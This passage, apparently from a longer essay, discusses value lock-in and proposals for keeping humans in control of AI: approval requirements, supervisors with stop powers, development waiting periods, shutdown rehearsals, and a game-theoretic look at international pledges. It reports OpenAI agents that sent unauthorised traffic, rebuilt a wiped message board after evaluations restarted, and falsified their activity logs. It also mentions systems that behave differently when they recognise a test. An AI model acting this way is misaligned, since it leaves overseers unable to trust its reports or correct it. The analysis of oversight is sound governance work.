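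Courts limit this kind of variation by following earlier rulings and accepted principles of interpretation. The models also agreed more, on the whole, when He and colleagues told them all to interpret a rule the same way, such as narrowly or broadly. A regime could also store one official interpreter with the text, which would remove disagreements between models.

The harder problem is that the world changes. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and 300 years later people can copy their minds into computers. A rich man makes a million copies of himself, and they all register to vote. The founders never considered this, so their stored interpreter has to decide whether each copy gets a vote, and either answer would be faithful to the text. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it can be unclear whether an AI's values have drifted or it has responded properly to new facts.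 A regime could avoid such cases by forbidding the technologies that create them. That would keep it stable, but it would have to give up most of what the future might offer, including any way to leave the Earth before the sun makes it uninhabitable in about a billion years.

### Rivals, and Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, and he names lock-in as one of the weak points in that argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he calls his earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in his thinking. He expects technology to weaken most causes of change, such as death and natural disasters, but sees no particular reason why it should end competition between societies. Governments could still attack one another or bargain under the threat of attack.

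He suggests ways competition might end anyway. Whoever first automates science might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The great powers might divide up space between them, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill adds that if defence permanently remains easier than attack, borders could become fixed without any world government, and AI could enforce treaties that neither side can break.

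Competition might not leave later generations in control, however. Karnofsky describes a future in which rival societies of digital beings fight over resources for so long that the hardest-working and most aggressive take over most of the galaxy. Nobody living in that future could stop it, even though no founder would have chosen it. He contrasts it with a future of real freedom and change, which people might have to protect deliberately.

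The philosopher Schliesser (2022) attacks the assumption about dominance more directly in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution could last millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and arm it. Schliesser answers that this is close to assuming world peace. He is right that such an agreement looks unlikely, but Finnveden and colleagues only describe what would follow from one. His objection gives a reason to doubt lock-in by treaty, but not lock-in by conquest, because a single country with a large enough lead might not need anyone's consent.

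Karnofsky's best argument for expecting lock-in is that it only has to happen once. A society that stays open this century can still close in the next, and may then never reopen. A 0.1 per cent chance of closing each year adds up to 63 per cent over a thousand years. The argument works only if closed societies stay closed. If they also have a 0.1 per cent chance of reopening each year, a society will be open about half the time in the long run.

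### Control by people who are gone

If lock-in worked perfectly, the founders of a locked-in world would achieve their goal more reliably than any ruler in history. They would choose the goal once and get it for a million years. Everybody born later would be unable to reset whatever the founders fixed, and so would have no control over it.

Even a very democratic founding would not help much. If ten billion people live at any one time and each lives for a century, about 100 trillion people will live under the arrangement over a million years. A unanimous vote of everyone alive at the start would include only one in ten thousand of them.

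The founders can lose control too. If they notice a mistake the next day, a system that resists all change will also resist their attempts to correct it. They could avoid this by building a system that obeys only them, but they would then keep control only until they died, or permanently if they never died.

Some things may still be worth locking in. A permanent ban on slavery, for example, would take from later generations only the power to enslave one another. MacAskill has described a "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him as saying that he would prefer open-minded and exploratory values if lock-in has to happen, but would like it even better if the risk disappeared. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to protect open debate by restraining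 competition is also strong enough to permanently impose its own values on everyone, so it could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

### Entrenched clauses and a right to revise

Drafters of constitutions have already tried to make some rules impossible for later majorities to change. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. Its drafters had seen the Nazis destroy a democracy partly by legal means. But in March 1861 the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred the country from amending its constitution to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. The two provisions relied on much the same legal device, so whether entrenching a rule is good depends on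 the rule.

People also enforce these clauses, so people can abandon them. Judges can reinterpret a clause, officials can ignore it, and a revolution can replace the whole constitution. The Basic Law even provides for its own end if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. AI enforcement could block all of these ways out, including the unwritten ones. An amendment like the one of 1861 would then have survived the war that ended slavery.

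Founders might try to avoid the problem by locking in only a right to revise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest something similar, an institution that can be changed only through approved means, such as voting or moral reflection. Suppose AI guardians enforce a single rule that a two-thirds vote, confirmed ten years later, can change any other law. Later generations could then reset nearly all the guardians' goals.

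Later generations still couldn't change the voting rule itself. If repealing a law takes more than 60 per cent of the vote, a 60 per cent majority that wants to repeal an inherited law will lose every time. The founders would also have to decide who can vote, which again raises the problem of a rich man gaining votes by making a million copies of himself. And if the guardians let voters amend the rule, one generation could abolish the right to repeal laws for all later generations.

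The right to revise could also survive only on paper. If a regime has designed its citizens to be content, they will never use their vote to change anything, and their control will be as nominal as that of an official who confirms 400 refusals a day. A constitution that protects this right would therefore also have to protect people's ability to want something new, which is much harder to write down or check.

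Locking in the right to revise is still a lock-in, but a much smaller one, because enough voters could still overturn a bad tax law. They couldn't change a bad voting rule for as long as the guardians lasted. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living. If the guardians likewise shut down unless each generation renewed them, people would keep control even of the voting rule. But a generation that failed to renew them, perhaps because it couldn't agree on the terms, would lose their protection against anyone who wanted to rule for ever.

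## Arrangements proposed for keeping control

A constitution that expires every 19 years would let people change course once in a generation. Most current proposals for keeping control work on a much shorter timescale. They would have people approve important acts beforehand, give somebody the authority to stop a system, slow the building of new ones, or ensure that people can take a task back. In terms of Chin and colleagues' four conditions for control, nearly all of these proposals protect the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They do much less to help people choose goals, which is still a job for voters and parliaments.

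### Approval that requires understanding

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman assumed that AI would do roughly what people intend and would outperform them at almost every job, giving companies, armies and governments strong reasons to let it run things. He proposed building a "leash" into the AI that would make it ask a person for approval before any consequential act, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the act and its costs and benefits, rather than just press "Okay", so the AI might have to teach them the background and then quiz them.

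The quiz is meant to stop people approving things without thinking. Most testers approved a dangerous command that Anthropic showed them, and more would presumably have rejected it if they had first had to explain what it did. But if the lesson and quiz take half an hour, an official can approve only 16 acts in an eight-hour day, and a ministry with 400 refusals a day would need 25 officials. The leash makes more sense for a change to the rule behind the refusals, which may affect 50,000 people.

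Somebody also has to define "consequential". If payments over £100,000 need approval, a system may make ten payments of £99,000 to save time. A cap on the total would prevent this. Because the AI enforces the approval rule itself, it won't ask for approval if it fails to recognise that an act is consequential. A bank could add a check outside the AI by rejecting any large payment that lacks a person's signature.

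A more serious weakness is that the AI writes both the lesson and the quiz. A minister who answers every question correctly has understood the AI's account of the choice, but that account may leave out the option she would have preferred. An auditor or a rival system could write the quiz instead. Some good decisions may also be too complicated for anyone to understand, and the leash, taken literally, forbids them. Forbidding them seems right for a war plan, but less so for a cancer treatment that works for reasons no doctor can follow.

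Schulman calls his own idea "deeply flawed". He expects a lot of pressure to drop it because it slows everything down. He worries more that once regulators get involved, people in every threatened occupation could lobby for rules that keep their jobs, as he says the union for New York's subway conductors did. The arrangement would then protect jobs more than human control, and people would lose many of the benefits of AI.

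### Somebody who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues think people give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody in the organisation can refuse. They propose a named owner for every consequential decision, a supervisor with the authority to stop an AI company, and published figures for how long each system took to build and check.

The owner would sign a record before anyone acted on the decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. At the Dutch tax authority, Sandra Palmen's warning stayed hidden for three years. Under this rule, whoever overrode her would have had to sign for it at the time, in a record that an outside supervisor could read.

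Naming someone as the owner of a decision can make them too cautious. A surgeon, for example, can keep their death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge owners by whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the objections, rather than by how the decision turned out. They also want the owner to be senior, because a company could otherwise name a junior employee to take the blame. Green has a similar fear about human overseers.

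Some AI companies have agreed to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that no company has said who outside it can stop anything. They propose a supervisor to protect the ability to intervene. It would have a short, published list of powers to block training runs above a certain size, the release of models above a certain capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The companies would pay into a common fund, so that none of them paid its own supervisor.

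The arrangement is modelled on banking, where supervisors start with questions and warnings and can end by withdrawing a licence. Such supervision can fail. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had broad powers and had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. While the arrangement rests on a contract, an AI company whose supervisor blocked a project worth years of work could also withdraw from the contract or move the project abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting supervision will need a law.

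The published times are meant to show whether checking is keeping up with new models. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days, and an independent team needs 100 days to check each one. After 300 days, the company has built five models and the team has checked three. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company state in advance which checks must be complete before its next important step. The delay can be long even for insiders. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July.

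These figures measure effort, not safety, because a long review can still miss the problem. A company could also start the building clock late, or define a review so narrowly that the team always finishes on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to keep both clocks. They concede that no theory establishes that their measures will work. They also disclose an interest, since three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review.

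### Slowing the builders

Other proposals would slow AI development to give overseers more time. In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, which lists the number of signatories as more than 1,300, quotes their warning that they "could be close to automating AI research". They feared that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them.

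In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models in general. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

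Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Without the wait, each model can start work on its successor at once, and each successor may arrive sooner than the last. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people more time to find a fault and intervene before the model passes it on.

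Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which it may extend later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because a company keeps using its previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research 50 per cent faster, the old one does in 60 days what the new one could have done in 40, so the company loses only 20 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock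 conclude that his proposals would not.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85, when the driver needs to stop.

How long a wait needs to be depends on how quickly evaluators can detect a dangerous fault, and a wait achieves very little if nobody looks for faults. Similarly, whether slowing a car helps depends on how far the driver can see. With 40 metres of visibility, 50 km/h is slow enough because the car can stop in about 25 metres, but 85 km/h is too fast because stopping takes about 60. With one metre of visibility, both speeds are too fast. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are a reason to think that 14 days may be too short.

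### Being able to take a task back

Approval, supervision and waiting can all fail, so people also need to be able to recover from mistakes. An AI agent may keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. They cite a survey for a company that sells control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved and only one in five had a process for retiring agents. They treat these figures as rough.

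An expiry date protects the ability to reset goals, because someone has to decide again whether to keep the agent. Automatic renewal would remove this protection. An official who owns 3,000 agents with one-year terms has to renew about 12 every working day, and would probably soon renew them without checking. If benefit payments would stop when an agent expired, the ministry would never dare let it expire, so it needs another way to make the payments.

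To keep running while its software is being repaired, an essential service needs people who still know how to do the work. Suppose a ministry receives 4,000 claims a day and an official can decide 40. Replacing the software would take 100 officials. If the ministry keeps 25, they can decide the most urgent 1,000 claims each day during the repair. When the software is working, these officials could decide a random sample of claims themselves, which would keep them in practice and give the ministry an independent check on the software's decisions.

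Retained staff give the ministry another way to respond to a failure, which adds to its variety in Ashby's sense. The annual budget threatens their jobs, because cutting 25 people whose work a machine could do looks like an obvious saving until the machine fails. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites had made it seem unnecessary, and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. The navy could recover the skill because teachers and textbooks still existed. A ministry that had replaced its last caseworker twenty years earlier might find it much harder to recover the skills it had lost.

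Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a stop nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". The only way to be sure that a shutdown works is to try it. A ministry could switch its software off for one day a year and have the staff it has kept do the work. It might discover that the housing department's software needs the benefit figures by noon, or that the only engineer who knows the procedure is on holiday.

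Even a successful test may not show that the system will stay off. After OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had been misusing and wiped their message board, the agents built a new board within days of evaluations restarting. In a realistic rehearsal, staff would therefore check what happens after the restart. The rehearsal would also have to be unannounced, because staff can prepare for a drill they know about, and a system that recognises a test may behave differently in a real emergency.

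### Losing to a rival who drops the safeguards

All these arrangements take time or money, so a government or company that adopts them may lose to one that doesn't. According to a memo described by Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies that adopt foreign AI depend on the states that control it, while those that limit adoption may fall irreversibly behind in wealth and military strength. The memo's proposal is for these countries to pool their computing power, energy, talent and data and build advanced AI together. That would make them less dependent, but it would also add another competitor.

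A simple game shows why two rivals may both give up control even if neither wants to. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to keep people involved in military decisions. The numbers are invented. Higher is better, and each pair lists A's result first.

| | B keeps people in the loop | B removes them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in the loop | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A removes them | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

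A does better by removing its people whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B keeps its people, and 1 rather than 0 if B removes them. The same holds for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both remove their people and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3.

Verification can change the result. Suppose the two states let in inspectors, who have a chance *p* of catching a state that removes its people before it gains any advantage. The other state then does the same, and both get 1. Against a rival that keeps its people, a state that cheats can expect

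4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

This is less than 3 if *p* is more than one third. The inspectors can miss some violations, but they have to catch cheating before it gives a state a decisive lead. If that took less than a week, monthly inspections would be nearly useless.

Inspection doesn't fully solve the problem, because two states that have already removed their people may not put them back. With *p* at one half, a state that put its people back while its rival did not could expect only 0.5, compared with the 1 it gets now, so the two have to act together. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for companies, in which the binding stops take effect only once a set number have signed, as many treaties do.

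The game also leaves out the danger of removing people. Suppose a state that removes them has a chance *q* of losing control of its own forces, an outcome worth −10 to it. Removing people would then be worth 4 − 14*q* to a state whose rival keeps them and 1 − 11*q* to one whose rival doesn't. Once *q* is above about 9 per cent, a state does better by keeping its people whatever its rival does. Good evidence about the risk could therefore partly replace a treaty, though only if both governments believe it. If a disaster would also hurt the other state, both have more reason to want an agreement, but not much more reason to keep their people without one.

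Some arrangements would be easier to inspect than others. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites, and missiles are hard to hide. Human control of targeting is harder to inspect, partly because an army could change its software the day after the inspectors left. Waiting periods for AI companies look easier to verify, because a company's computers can record which model did which job. But OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs, so a separate system would have to keep the records.

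Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the competition with China makes Amodei's plan inadequate. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail. In the game above, that means keeping people in the loop first and hoping the other state follows, which is a reasonable gamble only if the United States can safely lose a few months.

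Companies can clearly accept some delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted that delay without any agreement. But it adopted only 14 days of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, which is roughly what we would expect from the game.

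### What governments have promised

Almost everything that governments agreed about human control of AI in the autumn of 2026 was a pledge rather than an enforceable duty. A pledge announces an intention but doesn't specify who checks compliance or what happens to those who don't comply.

On 21 September leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which declares that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release, governments for shared reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the next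 day Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

A smaller group signed a more specific text in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developers among them committed to building ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. They did not promise to rehearse a shutdown, and the declaration sets no penalty for a company that fails to build a way to do it.

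The American pledge has the clearest dates. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates make missed deadlines easy to spot, but the accord is voluntary, and an auditor hired by a company can report a problem without having the power to stop it.

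Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, appealed for an agreement with more members in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact could include the United States and China, which belong to the G20 but were missing from the September call. However, the G20 works by consensus, and Trump's position makes a binding text unlikely. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). British companies may therefore wait some time for any new duty.

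Journalists and voters can still hold a government to its pledges, and lawmakers can reuse the wording in a later law. In the game, though, a pledge without inspection leaves *p* at zero.

Aguirre wants every country to license AI systems before companies develop them and again before release, prosecute executives whose systems cause significant harm, and bar companies that don't meet basic safety requirements from its market. Barring companies would give a country with many customers some influence over foreign developers, even if it has no AI companies of its own. A small country would have less influence if it needs the technology more than the company needs its customers.

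California may act sooner, through the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state senator Josh Becker introduced in December. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised on the bill, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. From April 2027 the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for research on advanced AI. It would also bar them, for a set period, from using a new model to automate that research. This would make Amodei's waiting period a legal duty, but the bill has not become law.

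### The case against limits on developers

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, sees the companies' appeals as a strategy. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks suggested in September that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left with a public warning about the dangers of AI.

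The charge has some merit whatever anyone's motives are. If the paperwork costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.04% of revenue from a company with $50 billion but 20% from a rival with $100 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that large companies bear the fixed costs of oversight most easily. Noah (2026), writing from the political left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares the concern. He thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

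Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the charge well. Companies that want protection usually ask for one national rule that overrides stricter state laws, and for immunity if they follow it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the new law. Legislators can also exempt small firms. The California bill, for example, covers only developers that have spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model.

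*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) also reports, with approval, Sacks's argument that companies that want to slow down don't need the government's permission. Anthropic's six-week delay proves this. But a company that slows down alone can't make its rivals do the same, so a modest voluntary delay doesn't show that a long one would be possible without a law.

Other critics would focus instead on societal resilience, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Limits on developers work only if they cover everyone who can build a dangerous system, so one company abroad or one freely available model can defeat them. A hospital that can run on paper for three days is safer against an attack by any AI, whoever built it, and this protection doesn't depend on a treaty. Keeping some caseworkers and practising shutdowns are also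 forms of resilience.

This argument is strong for attacks and accidents that a society can survive and learn from, but weaker when the danger comes from the governing system itself. A hospital's paper records don't help if the software that runs the army obeys the wrong person, and after some failures nobody would be able to learn anything. Resilience also takes time to build, and limits on developers can provide that time. During its delay, Anthropic moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times.
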